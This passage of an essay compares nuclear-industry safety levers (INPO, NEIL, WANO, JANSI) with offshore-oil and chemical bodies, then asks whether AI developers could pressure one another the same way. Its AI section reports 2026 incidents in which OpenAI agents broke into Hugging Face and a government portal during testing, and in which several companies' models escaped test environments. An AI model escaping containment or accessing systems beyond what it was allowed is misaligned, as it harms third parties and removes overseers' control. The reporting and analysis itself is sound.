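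The safety improvement after the plant sales may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated her analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The estimated effect shrank a lot, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The sales probably did no great harm to everyday safety, but it is much less certain that they helped.

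The evidence for an effect on output is stronger. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. Their 2011 working paper valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, used additional years of data and confirmed that reactors that were sold produced more. Mergers and sales happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The sales probably mattered more, since larger fleets seem to explain little of the gain.

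These studies can't measure INPO's effect, because both the sold and unsold plants stayed in INPO, and the method subtracts anything that affected both groups equally. They do show how small NEIL's premiums are next to ordinary profit. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) estimates that an extra hour of operation at a typical plant is worth about $120,000 in profit. At that rate, the $4.2 million that South Texas paid NEIL in 2013 equals about 35 hours of operation.

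Hausman thought the sold plants became safer because their owners had more to lose from a shutdown, but she added that this depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants. She also thought an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

Very high electricity prices can make plants less safe. Taylor and Wolak point out that wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when a reactor's running costs were about $15. A 1,000-megawatt reactor could then earn almost $3 million an hour, and its owner might be tempted to put off a repair until prices fell.

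### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

Postponed work nearly caused an accident at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. During the 1990s the water began leaking through cracks in one of the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. Workers saw boric acid on the lid during several refuelling outages but did not clean it all off. By 2000 some of it was rust-coloured, and rust particles later clogged filters elsewhere in the building.

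In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait for its next refuelling outage. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

In March, workers repairing the tubes found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it had started to bulge. If it had burst, the emergency pumps would have had to keep the core cool, and engineers later found faults in that equipment.

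The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC.

INPO has not published the grade it gave Davis-Besse before the discovery, so it is hard to say whether other chief executives thought the plant was well run. The NRC considered it a good performer. INPO's teams kept visiting while the acid built up, and apparently either missed what it meant or failed to persuade the company to act. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, INPO had seen the main problem and the company ignored it.

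| Lever | Why it didn't prevent the damage |
|---|---|
| Federal backstop | The NRC drafted a shutdown order but did not issue it |
| Pressure among chief executives | They could press FirstEnergy only about problems that INPO had found |
| Insurance | NEIL relied on INPO's ratings and its own inspections, which apparently missed the danger |
| Executive pay | FirstEnergy's own investigation found that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety |
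| Training accreditation | It covered courses, and the reactor's lid was outside its scope |

The NRC had the power to close the plant but chose to allow the delay. Its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion.

Several of INPO's levers depend on the same evaluation. If INPO's team misses a problem, the chief executives have nothing to ask about, and the insurer has no reason to raise the premium unless its own inspectors find it. Having many levers helps when a company knows about a problem and won't fix it, but much less when nobody has recognised it.

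INPO responded by trying to get plants to recognise such problems earlier. In November 2002 it sent its members a report on Davis-Besse. It wanted managers at every plant to discuss the case, assess their own safety culture, and look for odd conditions that nobody had properly explained. In 2004 it published a set of principles for a strong safety culture, which gave its evaluators a clearer basis for criticising managers who put production first. These sensible changes might have helped at Davis-Besse, where many people had seen the rust but nobody had insisted on finding its source.

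### Is INPO too lenient or too expensive?

Davis-Besse lends some support to the Union of Concerned Scientists' objection that INPO has a conflict of interest. But NRC inspectors, whom the industry doesn't control, also missed the hole.

INPO's early evaluation reports, which it sent to the whole industry, are better evidence that members' interests affected what INPO was willing to write, at least when other people could read it. Taylor and Wolak recount that Rees read dozens of these reports and thought INPO was softening its criticism because powerful chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its former chief executive James Ellis said that discussions became more candid.

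INPO's founders considered a board of outsiders but chose utility executives because they thought the industry would not respect anyone else. They were probably right, since even a very strict inspector achieves little if the companies ignore it. INPO has also been harsh at times, giving Peach Bottom its lowest grade twice. But a few harsh grades don't prove that the rest are fair. The NRC or another outside body could check by sending its own experts on a random sample of evaluations, having them grade the plants separately, and comparing the results in private.

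Jack Devanney, who writes a blog arguing for cheaper nuclear power, has the opposite complaint. He thinks INPO is far better than the NRC at making plants safe but pays no attention to cost. He notes that INPO's chief executive never mentioned cost or economics in 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019. He blames this partly on INPO's monopoly, and says the big utilities that control it have little desire to help new competitors.

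INPO's dues are small. Its whole budget comes to about $1.2 million a year per reactor, or roughly 14 cents per megawatt-hour for a large one. Utilities spend more on the work they do to satisfy its inspectors. A reader who had apparently worked at a plant commented under Devanney's post that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought it was wrong. So a plant may do what INPO asks even when it isn't worth the money.

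Place told Camacho that costs fall as plants get closer to excellence. This is a good answer where INPO's advice prevents breakdowns, but it doesn't apply to a measure that slightly reduces the risk of a meltdown and has no effect on output. Somebody has to decide how much such a measure is worth, and INPO does not publish a comparison of its costs and benefits.

Devanney would have inspectors report to insurers and let plants choose among competing inspection firms, much as shipowners do. Insurers would want good inspections because they would pay for accidents, but they would lose business if they demanded too much. Plants could choose the most lenient firm, so Devanney would require insurers to approve the firms. This safeguard works only if insurers would bear most of the cost of an accident, and he accepts that Congress would first have to repeal the Price-Anderson Act, which limits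 what they would pay.

### How to separate one lever from another

A bad INPO grade can activate several levers on a company at once. If the plant then improves, even someone who knew all the grades couldn't tell which lever was responsible. To isolate one lever's effect, researchers need cases where it changed and the others stayed much the same.

| Lever | Possible comparison | Who has the data |
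|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | Plants before and after their owner adopts a bonus tied to INPO measures, compared with other plants | Partly public |
| Pressure among chief executives | Whether plants improve straight after the exit meeting or only as the annual conference approaches | INPO |
| Insurance | Utilities that can pass premiums on to customers, compared with those that can't | NEIL and INPO |
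| Training accreditation | Programmes that narrowly avoided probation, compared with those that narrowly received it | The Accrediting Board |
| Federal backstop | How well plants fix known faults soon after an NRC inspection, compared with two or three years later | Mostly public |

Outsiders could study executive pay first, using proxy statements and the NRC's published reports of events at each plant. They would have to watch for companies that changed the bonus because a plant was already in trouble. The accreditation comparison would be easier to interpret, since programmes on either side of a close decision are probably much alike. But the Board puts so few programmes on probation that there would be few cases to study.

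INPO could give independent researchers its grades from more than 20 years ago. Most of the executives have retired, so few people would be embarrassed, and plant staff would have little reason to be less frank with INPO today. Researchers could then test whether plants with poor grades later had more shutdowns and NRC violations than plants with good ones. They could also see how INPO graded Davis-Besse while its reactor lid was corroding.

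## What happens when other industries or countries copy only some of the levers?

American utilities face all of INPO's levers at once, so we can't tell from their record which ones matter. Other companies have set up similar bodies that lack some of the levers. The best known are WANO, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, the Center for Offshore Safety and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They differ from INPO in many other ways, so comparing them with it is only a rough test of which levers matter.

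### WANO's grades without a world regulator

WANO's members answer to dozens of national regulators, and no insurer covers them all. If WANO is dissatisfied with a plant, nobody in another country can close it.

Operators have nonetheless accepted WANO's reviews. WANO began requiring members to undergo peer reviews in 2006, and by 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one. The Fukushima accident happened a year later, at a plant whose owner was a WANO member. WANO then chose 12 areas to improve, including severe accidents, on-site fuel storage and the basics of safe design. Its earlier reviews had probably paid too little attention to these areas.

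Plants now get a review about every four years, with a follow-up visit two years later, according to WANO's *Peer review*. WANO also gives each plant a confidential numerical rating that compares its safety with that of the world's other plants (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A separate review every six years covers the company's head office, including how well it oversees its plants. Such a review might have helped at Peach Bottom, where INPO traced the operators' behaviour to head office.

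The findings go to the chief executive. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) says that even before a new plant starts up, a review is meant to give the chief executive an independent assessment of whether it is ready. This is useful because the managers building the plant may be reluctant to admit that it isn't ready.

Chief executives probably put less pressure on one another at WANO than at INPO. WANO has about 130 members and normally brings them together every two years, whereas INPO has 22 and meets annually. When WANO postponed its 2021 general meeting, its chairman and chief executive held regional meetings with members' executives instead, according to WANO (2024). An executive may also care less about the opinion of someone who runs reactors on another continent under a different government.

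If a member ignores a finding, WANO can raise it again at the follow-up visit, take it to the company's chief executive and ask other members to press for action. Expelling the company would end WANO's access to its plants, just as expulsion would for INPO. It would also be a weaker threat than expulsion from INPO, because most WANO members have no NEIL insurance policy to lose. WANO does not appear to have expelled any operator for ignoring a review.

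WANO's record therefore suggests that peer review can spread around the world without a common regulator or insurer. It is much harder to tell how often operators act on the findings, since the grades and reports are confidential. When operators do act, much of the pressure may come from national regulators. WANO could test this by comparing how quickly plants fix similar problems in countries with strong and weak regulators.

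### Japan's imitation of INPO

Japan's utilities set out to copy INPO. In November 2012, 20 months after the Fukushima accident, they founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which had about 140 staff by the following April.

Under the original plan, described in JANSI (2013), the chief executives of all the operators would meet about four times a year. JANSI's chairman would give them his recommendations directly, and they would commit to improvements in front of one another. The plan called this "peer pressure". Only the chairman could approve a technical evaluation, so a utility could not have it toned down.

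JANSI's first few years were difficult. Its president, Hiromi Yamazaki, wrote in slides for a government committee, *産業界における自律的継続的改善の取り組み* (山﨑 2024), that operators were struggling to meet the new safety rules that followed the accident, and that they and JANSI misunderstood each other about how independent JANSI should be. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, a national regulator that the government created in 2012, issued those rules.

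JANSI had no working system of grades during this period. A government working group called for changes in May 2014, and JANSI's president at the time, Takao Fujie, listed a plant rating system among its responses in *JANSIにおける原子力の自主的安全性向上に向けた取組みについて* (藤江 2015). At least some of the pressure for ratings therefore came from the government. JANSI then introduced its levers one at a time. (Japanese fiscal years begin in April.)

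| Lever | What JANSI did | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Graded plants on operating data | Fiscal 2016 |
| | Added scores from peer reviews | Fiscal 2017 |
| Membership fees | Raised or cut a utility's fee according to its ratings | Fiscal 2017 |
| Awards | Honoured the best plants in front of all the chief executives | Fiscal 2018 |
| Insurance | Prepared to link property premiums to ratings | Not in place by February 2024 |

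Of the levers, Japan seems to have copied the meetings of chief executives most fully. A plant's chief executive hears the results of a peer review first, followed by the heads of the other utilities. According to JANSI (2021), the chief executives received the ratings for fiscal 2019 in November 2020, and those ratings affected the fees for fiscal 2020. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *令和元年度版原子力白書*, a government white paper, describes the same sequence a year earlier. The chief executives have also sat on JANSI's board since 2018.

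INPO has no equivalent of the adjustable fee. The fee has one advantage over NEIL's 2013 ratings clause, which is that a utility can gain or lose money at any level, while the clause applied only to the worst grade. But Yamazaki gives no amounts, and an association's membership fee is unlikely to be large compared with the cost of an idle reactor.

JANSI wanted to replace the fee adjustment with an insurance discount, which it considered a more suitable financial incentive (JANSI 2022). It had intended to wait until every plant had restarted, but restarts were so slow that by 2024 it was trying to make the change sooner. American utilities own their insurer, NEIL, and could tell INPO to share their grades with it. Japanese reactors rely largely on a pool of commercial insurers, who may want evidence that the grades predict losses before they offer a discount. With so few reactors running,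 JANSI would have had little evidence to show them.

JANSI can also recommend that a utility shut down a plant, but it cannot order a shutdown. Its members have promised it free access to their information. The regulator can order a shutdown, and Japanese courts have stopped reactors as well, so public authorities have at least as much power to shut down plants as they do in the United States.

A working group member said at a 2018 meeting that JANSI could compel utilities only after the fact, and wanted a new body that could make them adopt safety measures in advance (minutes published by the economy ministry, METI 2018). The industry founded the Atomic Energy Association that year to take on this role and to represent the industry to the regulator. JANSI could then concentrate on reviewing plants, much as INPO leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute.

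JANSI (2022) gives an example of a review leading to action. A plant kept having fuel leaks because of stray objects in the water, such as wires that had fallen off brushes. After a peer review criticised this, its managers studied foreign guidelines, visited other plants and introduced brightly coloured covers, bags and ties that were easier to spot. A later review called the plant a model for others. But JANSI chose the example and doesn't say whether the managers were responding to the grade, their chief executive or the leaks.

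Yamazaki also reports that unplanned shutdowns have fallen and that peer pressure is working, but it is too early to give JANSI much credit. By February 2024 only 12 reactors had restarted, all of the same general type, and JANSI called its assessment provisional. Those reactors had also just undergone expensive upgrades to satisfy the new regulator.

JANSI's delays are more informative. Japan had suffered a terrible accident and had a successful American model to copy, yet JANSI took about four years to start grading plants and still had no link to insurance more than 11 years after its founding.

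### The Center for Offshore Safety

In the oil industry, too, one company's accident affected the others. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. The government suspended deepwater drilling, even for companies that had nothing to do with BP's well. According to early reports, insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 percent.

In January 2011 the oil spill commission recommended an industry safety institute modelled partly on INPO. Two months later the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group, created the Center for Offshore Safety. *Changing Business as Usual* had advised against giving this job to API. The commission called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" because it worked by consensus and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

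The table compares the commission's proposal with what the industry built.

| | The commission's proposal | The Center |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from API | Part of API |
| Who inspects | The institute's own staff, with experts on loan from companies | Outside audit firms that the Center accredits |
| What they examine | Safety culture, from design to the investigation of accidents | Mainly the company's safety and environmental management system |
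| Who learns the results | Members share findings, and companies could have to show their scores to directors and insurers | The company and the federal regulator, while the Center publishes combined data |
| Government's role | Could make access to offshore leases depend on taking part | Requires the audits but leaves membership voluntary |

Federal rules require offshore operators to have accredited firms audit their management systems, and the regulator has accepted the Center as an accrediting body. This resembles the NRC's acceptance of accredited training, although offshore operators choose and pay their own auditors.

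The Center's audits don't appear to produce anything like the INPO rating. A chief executive can learn from an audit that his company lacks a procedure or doesn't follow one, but that is less embarrassing than having a rating of 4 read aloud to his competitors.

The commission thought oil companies could not copy INPO exactly. American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs. By contrast, Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that his industry kept moving to new locations and adopting new technology. Oil companies also range from global giants to small independents, and they have more commercial secrets to protect than nuclear operators do. They wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

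Contractors make grading harder too. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes how an oil company hires separate firms to run the rig, cement the well and do many other jobs. Their safety training was uneven, and the companies often lacked a view of the whole operation. Nine of the 11 workers killed on Deepwater Horizon worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. A grade for BP would have depended heavily on work by people it did not employ.

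Insurance would also be hard to copy. The largest oil companies can pay for their own losses, while small operators worried they could not afford higher premiums. At the time, federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for many kinds of damages at $75 million, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or broken certain rules. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but the effort stalled when members heard how it might affect smaller companies.

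These differences explain only some of the gaps between the proposal and the Center. There were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites, so INPO-style visits to the riskiest operations should have been possible. Utilities had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. The government had more leverage over oil companies than over utilities, because it controls the seabed they drill in. Nothing about offshore drilling required the industry to put its safety body inside its lobby group.

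American waters have had no blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since 2010. This is weak evidence that the Center made drilling safer, because such accidents were already rare and the government tightened its own rules at about the same time.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a better test, because many companies stayed out and researchers could compare them with members. In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the programme the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988.

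American members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbours. The association could expel a company that didn't comply. But members assessed their own progress, and for more than a decade the programme did not require outside inspections.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which companies report how much of each listed chemical their plants release. Their data covered more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996.

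A large plant normally releases more than a small one, and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted the releases by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of each size and type would normally emit. A hypothetical paint factory that emits 120 units when similar factories emit 100 would be 20 percent dirtier than expected. They then tested whether members' plants improved faster on this measure than non-members' plants.

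The study found no evidence that joining Responsible Care made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to join. This makes the result look worse for the program, since a dirty plant usually has more cheap improvements left to make.

The association could expel members, but apparently it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. King and Lenox thought the lack of credible sanctions let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The oil spill commission cited a more favourable account, in which executives from leading companies pressed laggards at industry meetings. That pressure may have been real, but without outside inspections, the executives had to rely largely on what laggards said about themselves.

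The study has limits. Companies estimate many of the releases they report, so a member that measured its pollution more carefully could appear to pollute more. Responsible Care might also have encouraged non-members to improve, which would hide some of its benefit. Most importantly, the study measured routine pollution rather than the kind of accident that prompted the programme.

Later research suggests that this last difference matters. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study published the same year, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. Both studies tried to account for companies choosing whether to join.

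If both results are right, members may have worked hardest on the problems that were expensive for them. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Calling Responsible Care a failure would then be too simple, at least for accidents.

In the mid-2000s the American association began to require certification by outside auditors. The two 2013 studies use data that end in 2001, so they can't show whether this helped. The results for ISO 14001, which also uses outside auditors, give some reason for optimism. However, a certificate mainly confirms that a company has a management system, and a chief executive can't use it to see how his plants compare with another company's.

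### The levers in each case

Early Responsible Care is the clearest evidence that shared fate and informal pressure are not enough. It had both but no peer inspections, and its members did no better on pollution. The other levers may depend on outside inspection, because executives, insurers and regulators all need to know which company is falling short. The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks also lacked peer inspections.

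These cases provide little evidence about insurance or executive pay, because none of the four bodies had made either a working part of its system. INPO's levers might all be needed together, or a few of them might produce most of the effect.

| Lever | WANO | JANSI | Center for Offshore Safety | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong within a country, weaker across borders | Strong after Fukushima | Strong after Deepwater Horizon | Present after Bhopal |
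| Public backstop | National regulators only | Strong | Federal regulator requires audits | Ordinary regulation, separate from the codes |
| Outside review | Peer reviews with confidential grades | Peer reviews with grades | Audits, apparently without grades | None at first; certification since the mid-2000s |
| Pressure among chief executives | Some | Results shared with all of them | Probably limited | Informal |
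| Insurance | None common to all members | In preparation in 2024 | No link | No link |
| Executive pay | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies |
| Training accreditation | None | None | Accredits auditors instead | None |
| Membership | Expulsion would cost WANO its access | Fees vary with ratings | Voluntary | Expulsion possible but apparently unused |
| Result | Reviews at every plant, effect unclear | Promising but provisional | Unclear | No gain on pollution before certification, possibly fewer accidents |

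## Could AI developers put pressure on one another as utilities do?

Unlike most American utilities, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for the same customers. An AI company may win business when a rival has to withdraw a model, so it has less reason to want that rival to be careful. But a disaster at one developer could still hurt them all, and a run of accidents in 2026 gives some idea of how much one developer's problems already affect the others.

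### Did OpenAI's accident hurt its rivals?

In July 2026, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.) Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of events in September, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, in some cases reaching live systems.

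The clearest harm to rivals so far is the prospect of new rules. An OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. On 10 November, the Australian government published the recommendations of a review of that breach and announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier developer operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. Similarly, after Three Mile Island, utilities with different reactors had to change too. However, Australia has not yet published a draft law or decided which companies it would cover.

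California is moving the same way. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that the governor released on 18 November, after dozens of incidents. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI alone in November, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit like this gives a company its own reason to be careful, much as the NRC's shutdown order did for Philadelphia Electric.

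The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. OpenAI's accident probably did not bring this investigation on its rivals, because Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

There is little sign that the accidents hurt rivals commercially. In mid-November Anthropic held the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). This was four months after the Hugging Face attack, and after Anthropic had admitted containment failures of its own. Investors evidently did not think the industry was in the kind of crisis that nuclear utilities faced in 1979. It is harder to say whether Anthropic also took customers from OpenAI, because nobody seems to have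 published figures on how many switched.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their rivals time by holding back models. At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He called that a very substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. A utility that shuts a reactor for repairs loses money, but it does not fall behind another utility.

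Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at one AI developer leads to new rules that cost a rival $100 million, but the rival also wins $150 million of the first company's business. The rival is $50 million better off, so it has no selfish reason to prevent the next accident. In the earlier illustration with 20 nuclear operators, an accident at any plant left every other operator worse off.

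But if an AI system killed many people, governments might stop all developers' work, as the American government suspended deepwater drilling for every oil company after BP's blowout. Amodei already wants Congress to let the government halt development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily. The worst accidents would therefore probably hurt all AI developers, but a breach that mostly embarrasses one company would not. Utilities behaved in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

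Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. His argument is reasonable for harm that falls on the developer itself, but less convincing for harm to others.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta.

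Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wrote that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, and that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO has no legal authority either, and no law makes utilities join it, so those two gaps alone would not stop the Forum from becoming effective. It matters more that the Forum's published terms do not mention inspections or grades.

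The Forum's main achievement is an agreement of March 2025 to share information among members. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously

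Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This is the closest thing the industry has to INPO's database of events. But nuclear operators have to report events by a deadline, while the Forum's members share voluntarily. Outsiders also can't tell whether a member that withheld information would face any penalty, because the full agreement is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

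*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), the best-known attempt to apply the nuclear industry's experience to the Forum, is optimistic. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and uses them to make five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. Simpson, Ortega and Trager argue that industry associations have been key to making both industries safer, and that voluntary schemes can be important in AI because the developers have the expertise and the money.

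The Forum's record since then supports the point about expertise. It once made sure that researchers at other companies heard about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. A government agency would have struggled to find those flaws itself, and the other companies could act on the warning immediately.

The record offers less support for the idea that sharing makes companies safe. All four companies that confirmed containment failures in 2026 belong to the Forum, and their agreement had been in force for more than a year. There might have been more failures without it. But INPO's warning about control rods did not stop Peach Bottom's operators from mishandling them, and INPO sends people to check whether plants have acted on its warnings, which the Forum does not appear to do.

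Recommendations to regulators also work only if a regulator can carry them out. Simpson and colleagues also addressed some of their advice to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the institute's successor now has $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent publications. The nuclear example is also less certain than Simpson and colleagues suggest, because INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate.

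### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. As a first step, he promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's appeal.

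This was an example of pressure among chief executives. No regulator had demanded embedded evaluators, yet when one company promised to host them, its main rival responded with a matching promise within hours. Making such a promise on social media is easy, but the companies then had to give the outside evaluators access.

Anthropic did so within five weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which study how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings.

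| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Set separately for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Kept from them | Customer data, privileged legal advice and, usually, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
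| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can remove details in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information, though in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The details of METR's terms come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) explains that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers by how open it is with them, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

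OpenAI's programme is more limited. Apollo Research has six people there for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has agreed to six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks more like consulting than inspection.

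The limit on access to staff may be the most serious of these restrictions. At Peach Bottom, it took people who worked the shifts to expose the sleeping operators. A worried engineer at OpenAI may be reluctant to talk if the assessor has to tell the company first. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives the company some reason not to refuse too often.

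Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of partners but thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, and did not mention the promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it asks only for independent assessments.

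It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's programme to credit to Anthropic's example, because OpenAI had also signed the accord, suffered a humiliating accident and been sued by the state of California. Anthropic's example may have mattered most for the programme's form, since OpenAI could have met the accord's terms without letting anyone work on site.

After the September exchange, the pressure came from former employees, researchers and journalists. If other chief executives complained to Altman about the gap, they did so privately. A nuclear executive who promises his peers an improvement has to face them again at the next INPO conference, but AI executives have no equivalent meeting. Amodei also seems to doubt that peer pressure is enough, since on 30 November he asked Congress to require embedded evaluators.

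### Grades, private meetings and letters to directors

Chief executives will not be able to tell from the evaluators' reports whether their companies are safer than their rivals. METR is assessing Anthropic's risks in general, Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, and Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. This work could be valuable, but it will not produce a number that someone could read aloud to a room of competitors.

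METR works at both companies and would be well placed to compare them, but for now it can't easily do so. Its team at Anthropic keeps its work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those barriers are a large part of why Anthropic lets the team in. Both companies would have to agree to a comparison, and the one that expected to do worse would probably refuse.

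Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release. That would be closer to INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other utilities, and a common set of tests would produce comparable results. But utilities have few trade secrets. Anthropic usually keeps the architecture of its models even from METR, for fear that evaluators who work for several companies might leak it, so the company is unlikely to share it with OpenAI's engineers. Rivals could still test a finished model from outside, but a check just before release would come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an earlier test.

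A private meeting like INPO's would be awkward too, because an AI executive could say that a rival's criticism is a sales pitch. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A grade from independent inspectors would be harder to dismiss than one from rival executives such as Altman or Musk.

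The easiest part of INPO's system to copy may be a letter to a company's board, like the one INPO's president sent to Philadelphia Electric's. No outside reviewer is known to have the right to send such a letter at an AI company, but OpenAI has an obvious recipient for one. Its non-profit parent's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety practices and is supposed to be able to stop a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

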